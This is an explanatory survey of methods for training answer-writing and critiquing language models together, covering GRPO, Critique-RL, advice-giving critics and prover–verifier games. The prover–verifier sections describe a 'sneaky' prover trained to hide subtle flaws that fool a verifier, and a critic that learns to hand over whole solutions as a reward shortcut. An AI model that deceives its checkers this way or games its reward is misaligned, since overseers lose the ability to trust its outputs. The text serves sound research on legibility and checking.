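# Training answer-producing and critiquing language models together

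## What answerers and critics are, and how training both is compared with training one

After a first phase of training on a very large body of text, developers train large language models further to make their answers correct and useful. Most of this further training covers only one role, writing the answer. A smaller family of methods also trains a critic. One model writes an answer, another model (or the same model under a different instruction) checks or criticises it, and each learns from what the other produces. The idea is that a better critic gives the answerer better corrections to learn from, while a better answerer leaves the critic subtler mistakes to find. It is hard to establish whether the pair gains more than an answerer trained alone for as long.

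The *answerer* is the model or role that produces the answer. Research papers also call it the generator, solver, actor, prover or policy. The *critic* is the model or role that assesses an answer in words, and some papers call it the reviewer. A *verifier* is a critic whose output is, or ends in, a verdict or score on correctness. In *joint training*, both roles learn, in turns or at once. In a *one-role control*, only one role learns and the other stays *frozen*, meaning its weights do not change. Reinforcement-learning texts, including Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), also use "critic" for a network that predicts future reward as a number and does not write comments.

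*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) includes a small problem that illustrates the two roles. The task is to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. The model correctly reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but wrongly wrote that 192 leaves remainder 1. On a second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying, got 24, and correctly answered 3. Between attempts, it received only a stock instruction saying there might be an error. A critic would instead give more specific feedback, such as "The substitution is fine, but 7 × 27 is 189, so 192 leaves remainder 3." The answerer would then use that critique to revise its answer.

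*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures two abilities of a critic separately. *Discriminability* is how accurately the critic judges whether an answer is right, and *helpfulness* is how well its feedback lets the answerer repair a wrong one. A critic can be good at one and poor at the other. For example, it might correctly reject the answer above but then tell the answerer to redo the substitution.

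### How the models are trained

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the trainer supplies inputs and finished outputs, and the model learns to predict each token of the output from what precedes it. Lambert describes this as applying the loss function of the first training phase to different data, with the prompt masked so that the model learns to write responses and not questions. The outputs are worked solutions for an answerer and good critiques for a critic. The model learns to imitate these outputs and never sees worse ones for comparison.

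*Preference optimisation* supplies that contrast. The most widely used version takes its name from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO. Each training example holds an input x, a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, and training lowers the loss

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] ).

π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of its starting point, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely π stays to the copy. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred output, relative to the copy, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of output pairs, often written by an earlier version of the model or by other models. Lambert gives this as one proposed reason why such methods may have a lower maximum performance than methods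 that train on fresh outputs.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on outputs it generates during training. The model writes several outputs, a reward function scores them, and the update makes those that scored higher than expected more probable and the rest less probable. An output's *advantage* is its score minus the expected score. In mathematics, the reward is commonly an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the final answer or verdict is correct.

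Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets its expectation from a value network, which textbooks call the "critic" and which predicts the eventual reward at every token. PPO also limits the size of each step. It computes the ratio of a token's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that wrote the text. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the desired direction, the token contributes nothing further to the update.

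Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the limit on step size and drops the value network. That network is typically another model of about the same size as the one in training, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same input and measures each against the others:

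advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same calculation works for a critic. The critic writes several critiques of one answer, the answerer revises after each, and each critique is rewarded according to how good the resulting revision is.

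### Which weights change, and when

The answerer and the critic can be separate models trained in turns. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) do this for creative writing and research reports in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. In each round, they first hold the answerer fixed and sample several critiques of the same draft. A judge model scores each critique together with the revision it led to, and they use those scores to train the critic by GRPO. The updated critic then helps produce new revisions. When a revision is better than its draft, they train the answerer by DPO to prefer the revision. This teaches the answerer to write on its first attempt what it would otherwise have written only after criticism. They repeat the cycle because a critic trained on an earlier answerer becomes less suited to the answerer as its mistakes change.

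Two sets of weights can also learn at once. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a loop in which a generator answers and an evaluator returns a verdict and a critique. The generator tries again unless the verdict is "correct", with up to three attempts in mathematics. In one version, each role has its own adapter, a small set of added weights on top of a fixed base model, and both adapters learn from the same batch of exchanges. Every role receives the same outcome reward. This is simple but crude, because the reward doesn't separate one role's contribution from the other's, and a wrong intermediate answer is also rewarded if the final answer is correct.

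Finally, a single model can play all the roles. In *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the same model writes questions about long documents, answers them and verifies the answers, and a single update adds up the GRPO objectives of the three roles. With groups of eight, each question yields eight answers and sixty-four verdicts, so *SPELL* discards most of the verdicts to keep verifying from outweighing answering in training.

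*Stronger-MAS* (2025) calls training one model for all roles "role-sharing" and training a separate model for each role "role-specialized". Early evidence on which works better is mixed. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compared the two for a searcher and an answer writer, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The shared model was slightly ahead early in training, but the separate models overtook it later. Zeng and colleagues also found that separate adapters learn faster and usually peak higher, but they traced the shared model's lag to how the loss was averaged. Averaging over each output's own tokens gave the role with short outputs more than an even share of the update. After they reweighted the shares, the shared model learned as fast and peaked as high as the separate ones, and its performance also declined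 later, as theirs did. A shared model may therefore do worse in such a comparison because of an untuned setting.

### What a revision does to accuracy

*First-attempt accuracy* is the share of problems the answerer gets right before any critique, and *final accuracy* is the share it gets right after the last revision. The difference between them shows only the net effect of corrections and new errors. The *incorrect-to-correct rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that revision corrects, and the *correct-to-incorrect rate* is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong.

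Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems, before giving it any special training. It scored 52.6 per cent at first and 41.4 per cent after trying to correct itself, having repaired its answers to 4.6 per cent of all problems and spoiled its answers to 15.8 per cent. In terms of the rates just defined, it repaired about 10 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled 30 per cent of its right ones. Papers differ on which denominator they use, and the same behaviour looks much milder when reported as a share of all problems.

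The rates and the accuracies obey an identity:

final = first × (1 − correct-to-incorrect) + (1 − first) × incorrect-to-correct.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend it to repeated revision. If both rates stay constant from round to round, accuracy approaches the incorrect-to-correct rate divided by the sum of the two rates, whatever the starting accuracy. They found that the predicted curve closely matched accuracy over five rounds of self-correction across several models and datasets. Applied to the Gemini figures, the formula gives a limit near 24 per cent, so more rounds would have lowered accuracy.

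The identity also matters for judging joint training. If a critic's feedback repairs 25 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of right ones, it adds 7 points to the accuracy of an answerer that starts at 60 per cent. At the same rates, it adds only 1 point when the answerer starts at 80 per cent, because there are fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil.

### The four-cell comparison

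Measuring what joint training adds requires the final accuracy in four conditions: neither role trained, only the answerer trained, only the critic trained, and both trained. The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Final accuracy (invented) | Critic untrained | Critic trained |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerer untrained** | 60% | 64% |
| **Answerer trained** | 68% | 74% |

The jointly trained pair scores 14 points higher than the starting pair, but training the answerer alone already gives a gain of 8 points, and training the critic alone gives 4. If the two gains simply added up, the pair would reach 72 per cent. It reaches 74, and the extra 2 points are the *interaction*: 74 − 68 − 64 + 60. A negative interaction would not be surprising, because a stronger answerer makes an unchanged critic less useful. It would not by itself make joint training a bad idea either. At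 71 per cent, for example, the interaction would be −1, but the pair would still beat either one-role control.

A positive interaction could mean that the roles had to learn from each other, or only that a good answerer and a good critic work well together, however each was trained. A fifth run can distinguish these explanations by training each role against a frozen partner and then pairing the two trained models. If that pair also scores 74, learning from each other added nothing to the score.

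An effect of two points is also hard to measure reliably. Zeng and colleagues treat differences of less than about 2 points between the peaks of their runs as ties. An interaction combines four measured accuracies, so it also combines their errors. On a test of 1,412 problems, the size of their mathematics set, an accuracy near 65 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the four measurements are independent, the interaction has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Using the same problems in all four cells usually reduces this error, but random variation between training runs increases it.

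The cells must also match in the number of training rounds. Xi and colleagues kept their answerer frozen throughout and gave their three-billion-parameter critic a second round of training, which raised final accuracy on MATH from 48.6 to 51.0 per cent. This 2.4-point gain came from repetition alone and is larger than the whole interaction in the invented table. If a jointly trained pair had two rounds of training and its controls had only one, such a gain would be wrongly attributed to joint training.

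Training compute raises a slightly different issue, because a joint run trains both an answerer and a critic. To measure the interaction, it is enough that each role gets the same amount of training in the joint run as in its own control. Someone deciding how to allocate compute needs a further control, an answerer that also receives the compute the joint run used on the critic. If that extra compute raised the answerer from 68 to 74 per cent, training the critic would have been an inefficient way to improve the answerer. The number of update steps is a poor measure of compute, because scoring eight critiques by their results also requires generating eight revisions.

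The two setups can also differ in inference compute, the computation used when the trained system answers a question. An answer, a critique and a revision are three outputs, and an answerer alone could use the same compute to make three attempts and take a majority vote. Xi and colleagues tested this with a seven-billion-parameter model on MATH. An answerer trained by reinforcement learning scored 49.8 per cent with one attempt, 52.4 with a vote over three and 56.8 with a vote over twelve. A frozen answerer with their trained critic reached 58.4 in one pass of answer, critique and revision. They matched the number of outputs but not their length, though extra attempts do not explain the gap.

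In the loop that Zeng and colleagues trained, extra tokens explain far more of the gain. With separate adapters for the generator and evaluator, the loop beat a single trained answerer in mathematics by 7.6 to 8.6 points at all three model sizes tested, when each response was limited to 5,120 tokens. The evaluator had mostly learned to send back attempts that hit this limit unfinished, and the generator had learned to complete them on the next turn. Giving the single answerer one longer response closed most of the gap at the two larger sizes. At those sizes, a fixed rule that returned every unfinished attempt also did about as well as the trained evaluator.

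## Training one role while the other stays fixed

Xi and colleagues found that the obvious way to train a critic for a frozen answerer, rewarding it whenever the answerer's revision is correct, produced poor critics. They tried this on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with Qwen2.5-3B, an open three-billion-parameter model, in both roles.

They compared three rewards. The simplest gave 1 for a correct revision and 0 for a wrong one. The second subtracted the correctness of the original answer, giving 1 for a repair, 0 for no change in correctness and −1 for making a right answer wrong. Both made the critic too conservative. It encouraged the answerer to leave its answers alone, which lowered the correct-to-incorrect rate but did little to raise the incorrect-to-correct rate. It makes sense that both failed in the same way, because a critic cannot change whether the original answer was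 right, so subtracting that term does not alter which critique of a given answer scores best. The third reward gave 1 for a repair but only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. It made the critic too aggressive, so it repaired more wrong answers but kept spoiling right ones.

The reward determines when the critic should object. Suppose that approval leaves an answer unchanged, while an objection repairs 10 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 30 per cent of right ones, roughly the rates at which the untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash did so when correcting itself. If the answer is right with probability p, an objection has an expected gain of 0.1 × (1 − p) and an expected loss of 0.3 × p under the simplest reward, so the critic should object only when p is below 0.25. If keeping a right answer is worth only 0.2, while repairing a wrong one is still worth 1, the expected loss falls to 0.06 ×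 p. The critic should then object whenever p is below 0.625, which includes many answers that are more likely right than wrong.

None of the three rewards depended directly on whether the critic's verdict was correct. During training, each reward made the critic better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

### Critique-RL's two stages

The remedy in Critique-RL is to train judgement first. In Stage I, the critic judges each step and then the final answer, and earns 1 if its final verdict matches the truth and 0 otherwise. What the answerer does next has no effect on the reward. Stage II brings the revision back:

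reward = (revision correct) + β₁ × (verdict correct) − β₂ × (distance from the Stage I critic).

The distance is a KL divergence, which measures how far the critic's output probabilities have moved. Both extra terms discourage the critic from learning to give more helpful-looking advice while getting worse at judging answers.

The critic first learns from 6,000 example critiques. The answerer learns from about 22,000 worked solutions and 12,000 revisions before its weights are fixed, so it can already use criticism.

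After supervised fine-tuning, the three-billion-parameter critic gave correct verdicts on MATH 66.5 per cent of the time, and final accuracy was 44.2 per cent. Stage I raised verdict accuracy to 78.7 per cent but final accuracy only to 45.9 per cent. Stage II raised them to 82.8 and 48.6 per cent. Better verdicts evidently did little for final accuracy until the critic also learned to give advice that the answerer could use.

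The table gives the results with seven-billion-parameter models. STaR repeatedly fine-tunes the critic on its own critiques that led to correct revisions. Retroformer (with PPO) and CTRL (with GRPO) use reinforcement learning with a reward based on the answerer's results. Xie and colleagues developed CTRL for code in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using feedback from running programs to write its initial training critiques. The table therefore shows how CTRL performs in a setting that another method was developed for.

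| Critic | MATH accuracy | MATH verdicts correct | GSM8K accuracy | AQuA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74 | – | 75.66 | 63.39 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.84 | 67.59 | 78.77 | 59.45 |
| STaR | 54.06 | 69.71 | 80.52 | 57.87 |
| Retroformer | 52.34 | 68.03 | 80.82 | 63.39 |
| CTRL | 53.86 | 71.42 | 81.35 | 64.96 |
| Critique-RL | 58.40 | 85.20 | 87.72 | 65.75 |

Critique-RL performs best throughout, and its lead is clearest on verdicts. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, it beats CTRL by only two questions out of 254. The critics without reinforcement learning made the answerer do worse there than it did alone.

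The order of the stages seems to matter less than rewarding verdicts at some point. The differences were small for the smaller model on MATH. Skipping Stage I but keeping the verdict reward in Stage II lowered the score by 1.0 point, while keeping Stage I but removing both protective terms from Stage II lowered it by 1.3 points.

How well training only the answerer works depends on what the answerer learns to do. The answerer that trailed the critic system by more than 8 points on MATH was trained only with ordinary reinforcement learning on first attempts. But Xi and colleagues also trained a single seven-billion-parameter model with SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues' self-correction method, and it reached 56.5 per cent. That is within 1.9 points of Critique-RL, so most of the advantage over ordinary training is available without a separate critic.

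Gains are also smaller when the answerer is stronger. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the answerer, the seven-billion-parameter critic raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 79.1 to 80.3 per cent. A test on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions, suggests that a second attempt can help even when the criticism is poor. With a reasoning model as the answerer, the supervised critic raised accuracy from 21.6 to 29.8 per cent, although only 24.4 per cent of its verdicts were correct. Critique-RL's critic more than doubled verdict accuracy, to 51.1 per cent, but added only 0.6 points to answer accuracy.

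### Advisers that learn from task outcomes

In mathematics, the critic comments on a finished answer, but an agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools and reading the results, may need advice partway through. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caddie, a method for training critics to give such advice. The frozen agent works up to a randomly chosen step. The critic then writes 16 alternative pieces of advice for that step, and the agent continues from each one to the end of the task. The reward for each piece of advice depends on whether the agent succeeds after receiving it, and a variant of GRPO compares the 16 rewards to update the critic. Caddie doesn't separately train the critic to give verdicts, because an intermediate search often isn't simply right or wrong.

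At test time the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task. A four-billion-parameter agent was tested on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts. When searching a supplied set of passages without advice, it succeeded 21.6 per cent of the time. Its success rate rose to 23.3 per cent with an untrained critic of the same size, 29.1 per cent with the much larger Kimi K3 as an untrained critic, and 46.9 per cent with the trained critic. When the agent had to search Wikipedia instead, it succeeded 21.1 per cent of the time with the trained critic and 19.2 per cent with Kimi K3, a difference within the measurement error.

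The critic trained with a weak agent also helped agents that were not part of its training. With the supplied passages, it raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 46.6 to 55.9 per cent and Kimi K3's from 38.6 to 51.0 per cent. Its advice evidently included something generally useful about searching.

Such a reward can also turn the critic into a second answerer. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic on step-by-step mathematics, it began writing out solutions for the agent to copy after a few hundred training steps. This is optimal under the reward, because if the agent always copies, a correct solution earns 1 every time, which is the most any hint can earn. It is harder to do on tasks that require outside information, because the critic can't write out an answer that depends on something nobody has looked up yet.

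The critic can take the same shortcut in Stage II of Critique-RL, which also rewards correct revisions in mathematics. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 600 critiques that had led to repairs, and it rated 93.3 per cent of them as high quality. This suggests the critiques were accurate, but a critique that contained the full solution might have earned the same grade.

### When good criticism changes nothing

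Critique-RL's answerer had been trained to revise, and Caddie rewarded its critic only according to what the agent did next. Without either kind of training, accurate criticism can fail to improve the answer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on 4,181 olympiad-level problems, without further training. In the pipeline, a planner breaks up the problem, a solver writes the answer and a reviewer approves it or sends it back. In the group discussion, three peers work on one shared answer and must all approve it.

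In the pipeline, 86.1 per cent of the reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error, compared with 64.4 per cent in the discussion. But when a warning was justified, the pipeline changed its answer only 33.6 per cent of the time, while the discussion did so 93.5 per cent of the time. Justified warnings led to a repair in 5.1 per cent of cases in the pipeline and 28.6 per cent in the discussion. Final accuracy was 85.2 per cent for the pipeline and 89.2 per cent for the discussion, which used about 50 per cent more tokens.

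Ignored warnings account for only part of the difference in repairs. The pipeline's changes also succeeded less often, at roughly 15 per cent compared with 31 per cent for the discussion (repairs divided by changes). But the discussion's greater readiness to change led it to abandon more right answers when a warning was false. It kept them only 71 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the pipeline.

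The two systems differ in too many ways to show that ignoring criticism caused the gap in accuracy, so Yang and colleagues also varied the pipeline itself. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each criticism lowered accuracy to 82.5 per cent, and justified warnings changed the answer only 17.5 per cent of the time. Placing the criticism directly in the solver's working text raised accuracy to 86.3 per cent, yet the answer still changed less often than in the original pipeline, 22.7 per cent of the time. In a smaller test with Gemma 3 models, the pipeline again had the more precise reviewer and acted on far fewer justified warnings, but it was more accurate than the other system, at 65.6 per cent against 58.7. A solver must act on criticism to repair an answer, but a system that does so more often isn't always more accurate.

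The timing of advice also affects the agent's score. In a test on MuSiQue where the agent could not choose when to receive advice, it scored 17.8 per cent when a Caddie critic gave advice at step 3 and 33.7 per cent when the same critic, with the same weights, gave advice at step 5.

### Training only the answerer

The critic can instead stay fixed while the answerer learns from its critiques. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a strong model can learn this way from a weaker one. In its method, on-policy critique distillation, the strong model answers a question eight times, the weak model criticises each answer, and the strong model revises it. The method keeps a critique only if the revision is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness.

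The strong model then acts as its own teacher. As teacher it sees the question and the critique, and as student only the question. Both assign probabilities to each next token of the original answer, and training minimises

Σₜ KL( π(· | question, answer so far) ‖ π(· | question, critique, answer so far) ),

with the teacher's probabilities held constant. The student thus learns to predict as it would have done had it seen the critique, and needs no critic afterwards. Each epoch repeats the process on fresh answers, so the material changes with the answerer even though the critic does not.

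With Phi-4-14B as the strong model and a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, average accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 61.6 to 68.7 per cent, and the gain lasted to the end of training. On 121 held-out science questions from GPQA, a smaller model in the strong role rose from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent at its best epoch but ended training at 39.3 per cent.

No run trained the strong model without critiques, for instance on its own correct answers, so it is unclear how much the critiques contributed to these gains. The filter also requires knowing which revisions are correct, and this information would be missing in the intended use, which is supervising models on tasks too hard for the supervisor to judge.

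Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, isolate the value of the critique much better. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, reviews every action a student agent takes. For each mistake, the expert writes an explanation and a corrected action. The training example includes the mistake and a message that it was wrong, and teaches the student to write the explanation followed by the correction. At test time the student acts alone, without criticism.

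The experiments covered four student models on customer-service tasks and a simulated web shop. Training on both an explanation of the mistake and the corrected action beat training on the corrected action alone in all eight combinations of model and task, by 8.4 points on average. The gain was 27.3 points in one combination and averaged 5.6 in the others. A more closely controlled comparison included the mistake in the student's context in both runs and varied only what the student learned to write next. Students that learned to write only the explanation beat those that learned to write only the correction in every case, by 5.0 points on average, even though they had never seen the right action for those mistakes.

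The expert was given the reference actions and the grading criteria. When it didn't have this information, the three smaller students scored an average of 7.5 points lower on customer service, and two of them did worse than students trained only on corrections from an expert that had it. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving the critic information that the answerer doesn't have. When Gemma 4 31B was both expert and student, criticism from the copy with the extra information still raised the student's score from 65.1 to 69.4 per cent on customer service and from 53.1 to 61.0 per cent in the shop.

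A second round of training, using the students' new mistakes and new critiques from the same fixed expert, improved all four students on the shop task, by 5.3 points on average. On the customer service task, two students improved and two got worse. An answerer can therefore gain from repeated rounds of criticism even if the critic's weights don't change.

### Training one role after the other

*Guided Verifier* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains both the answerer and the verifier, but in separate stages. Both are Qwen3-VL-8B models working on mathematics problems with pictures, and the verifier comments after every reasoning step. The verifier first learns by supervised fine-tuning on 2,792 dialogues in which a guide corrects a solver. Its weights then stay fixed while the answerer trains by GRPO with the verifier commenting on its work. The answerer's reward weights the final answer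 at 0.8, the share of steps the verifier did not fault at 0.1, and format at 0.1.

| Set-up on MathVista | Geometry | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained answerer alone | 67.31 | 64.06 |
| Untrained answerer, untrained verifier | 63.46 | 69.75 |
| Untrained answerer, trained verifier | 70.67 | 69.40 |
| Answerer trained and tested alone | 73.56 | 72.60 |
| Trained answerer, untrained verifier | 76.44 | 75.80 |
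| Trained answerer, trained verifier | 77.88 | 76.51 |

Adding the untrained verifier lowered the geometry score by almost 4 points and raised the algebra score by almost 6. Sun and colleagues describe the change as a rise from 67.31 to 69.75, but 67.31 is a geometry score and 69.75 is an algebra score. The final score of 77.88 is for geometry.

In a like-for-like comparison, training the verifier added 7.2 points on geometry when the answerer was untrained and 1.4 points, or three questions, when it was trained. The interaction in the four-cell comparison is therefore −5.8 points. On algebra, training the verifier made almost no difference with either answerer. Most of the final gain comes from training the answerer. The complete system scores about 4 points higher on each subject than the answerer trained alone, but it uses more computation on every problem.

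Polezhaev and colleagues reversed the order. They first trained their MuSiQue agent until it stopped improving, which raised its score from 21.6 to 49.7 per cent, slightly above the 46.9 per cent that the untrained agent reached with a trained critic. They then froze the agent and trained a new critic on its behaviour, and the pair reached 63.6 per cent. The critic added 13.9 points to the trained agent, compared with 25.3 to the untrained one, so the interaction is negative here too, but the pair scored far higher than either one-role control. Since the agent had already levelled off, training it for longer would probably not have closed the gap.

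The new critic was needed because the critic trained on the original agent added only 2.0 points to the trained agent's accuracy. A likely explanation is that the agent's own training had already taught it much of what the old critic's feedback contained. The agent's higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the small gain, because the same kind of critic had added 9.3 points to Qwen3.8-27B, which started only 3 points lower. With Wikipedia search, the old critic added more than the new one (4.8 points compared with 3.7), but the new one had trained only with supplied passages. A critic that becomes less useful as its agent is trained is called a *stale critic*. ECHO trains the critic alongside the agent to avoid this.

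## Prover–verifier games for solutions that are easy to check

In the schemes described so far, the answerer and the critic both work towards a correct answer. A *prover–verifier game* sets them partly against each other. The answerer, or prover, is rewarded for convincing a weaker verifier, and in part of the training it has to convince the verifier of something false, so a verifier that accepts whatever it reads will do badly. Critique-RL and Caddie train a critic to make answers more accurate, while a prover–verifier game aims to make answers easier to check, even if they become somewhat less accurate.

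### The original game

The idea comes from complexity theory. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier that is reliable but has little computing power. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, turned this into a game between two small neural networks. The verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question about an input. The prover sees the input and sends one message, and the verifier then gives a probability that the answer is yes. Training lowers two losses:

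verifier's loss = −log P(true answer | input, message)

prover's loss = −log P(yes | input, message).

The prover and verifier have identical losses when the true answer is yes, so they cooperate, but when it is no, the prover can lower its loss only by misleading the verifier.

A good verifier is *complete*, meaning that some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and *sound*, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

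Whether the game produces such a verifier depends on which player commits to a strategy first, as Anil and colleagues proved. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to whatever the messages reveal, and anything they reveal about the true answer helps it to say no when it should. The prover then does best by sending messages that carry no information at all. If the verifier commits first, it has to choose a rule that will survive the best attack the prover can find afterwards. (It must also commit before it sees the input, or it could just fix the right answer and check nothing.)

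When the verifier commits to its rule first, the stable outcome is a verifier-led *Stackelberg equilibrium*. The verifier chooses its rule by anticipating the prover's best response, and the prover then plays that response. In this version of the game, a protocol is complete and sound if and only if it is an equilibrium. If both players commit at once, a complete and sound protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover, because neither player gains by changing its strategy alone.

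In one experiment, Anil and colleagues used ten-by-ten images of red and blue pixels, each containing a single plus sign, and trained a verifier to decide which colour the plus was. The verifier could look at only part of the image, so it needed the prover to point it to the right place. For comparison, they trained a second verifier with a prover that always argued for the true answer. They then froze both verifiers and kept training provers to fool them.

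Both verifiers accepted every true case. The verifier from the game also rejected every false one, and it still rejected 99 per cent when an optimiser adjusted the messages directly instead of training a prover. The verifier with the cooperative partner rejected none, because it had been trained only on honest messages and had learned to accept messages without checking them. The results tables label these figures as precision, but they must be specificity, the share of false cases rejected, which is the term the captions use. A verifier that accepts every true case cannot have a precision of zero.

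### Completeness and soundness for written solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, adapted the game to language models. Its provers and verifiers came from the GPT-4 family and worked on school word problems from GSM8K. The verifier reads a problem and a written solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct; it no longer answers a question of its own.

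The goal was *legibility*, meaning how easily and accurately a reader can check whether a solution is correct. A legible solution need not describe how the model really found its answer. The verifier is mostly a training device here, and people are the intended readers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that *self-proving models* differ in that a fixed, hand-specified verifier questions the model about each answer at the time of use.

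With v for the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, the two properties become:

- completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and v = 1;
- soundness: for every problem and every prover of the same model family, an incorrect solution gets v = 0.

Unlike in the original game, completeness requires a correct answer. Soundness has to hold only against provers of the same family, because the verifier will read solutions only from that kind of model.

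The prover plays two roles, and a solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is incorrect. In the theory, any solution that fits the prover's current role must earn more reward than any that does not, and among solutions that fit, a higher verifier score must earn more. The verifier's loss is smallest when it scores correct solutions 1 and incorrect ones 0. Kirchner and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, the players are at a verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold.

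To prove this, first suppose the verifier fully accepts the helpful prover's solutions, all of them correct, and gives no credit to any wrong solution. The helpful prover already has the highest possible reward and the verifier makes no errors, so neither has a reason to change. The sneaky prover can't convince the verifier, but it would get even less reward for a correct solution, so it has no reason to change either. Now suppose the verifier gives some credit to a wrong solution. The sneaky prover's best response is to write that solution, which raises the verifier's loss above zero. A verifier that moves first would therefore have chosen a rule that gives wrong solutions no credit.

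That last step assumes that a flawless rule is available to the verifier. The experiments are meant to test roughly this assumption for a small language model. The theorem also lets the prover be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, whereas a real language model can express only some mappings and samples its outputs at random. Finally, nothing guarantees that training will find the equilibrium.

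Even in the original game, the link between equilibrium and proof depends on the restrictions in Anil and colleagues' theorem, such as the requirement that the prover always send the same message for the same input. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the link no longer holds when these restrictions are relaxed. They constructed a case in which a valid protocol exists, but being at a verifier-led equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for having found one. They also note that Kirchner and colleagues train with this same single-message protocol. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining how the training was designed than for predicting its result.

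### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues enlarged GSM8K with 100,000 synthetic problems and split the training set in half, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. Each round begins with the verifier. In the first round, it learns from solutions by the untrained prover. In later rounds, solutions by all the earlier provers replace some of these, with right and wrong solutions in equal numbers. The verifier gives each solution a score V, which can now be any number, and for a right solution z⁺ and a wrong solution z⁻ to the same problem, training lowers

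−log σ( V(z⁺) − V(z⁻) ),

plus a small penalty that keeps the scores near zero. As in DPO, only the difference between the two outputs matters.

The verifier's weights then stay fixed while the prover trains with PPO. One model plays both the helpful and the sneaky role, depending on the prompt. The helpful prompt asks for a detailed explanation of the solution. The sneaky prompt also asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer and tells the model not to point out the flaw. The verifier reads one solution at a time, unlike a debate judge, who hears both sides together.

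The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high on average as the helpful prover's right ones. Samples of these solutions go into the next verifier's training data so that the same trick no longer works. Both models then return to their initial weights, so only this growing collection of solutions carries over to the next round.

### The reward, worked through

The *signed relative convincingness* reward worked best in practice. For a given problem and role, the prover writes a group of solutions, and V′ is a solution's verifier score minus the group's average. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ for a solution that fits the role and −V′ for one that does not. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1 whether the solution is right or wrong.

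The table applies this to three solutions with invented scores. In training, the prover would write a separate group of solutions for each role, but the table uses the same three to show how the role changes the reward.

| Solution | Verifier score | V′ | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 3.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| B, incorrect | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
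| C, correct | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The helpful prover loses more for C, which is correct but unconvincing, than for B, which is wrong but fairly convincing. This violates the theorem's first condition, that a solution that fits the prover's role must always earn more than one that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues did this deliberately to make convincing the verifier the first priority.

They also tried a reward that follows the condition. A solution that fits the role gets its raw verifier score, and any other gets a constant −2, which is lower than practically any score. The helpful prover would then get 3.0 for A, −2 for B and −1.5 for C. This version trained worse. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell between the first and third rounds and rose again only from the fifth.

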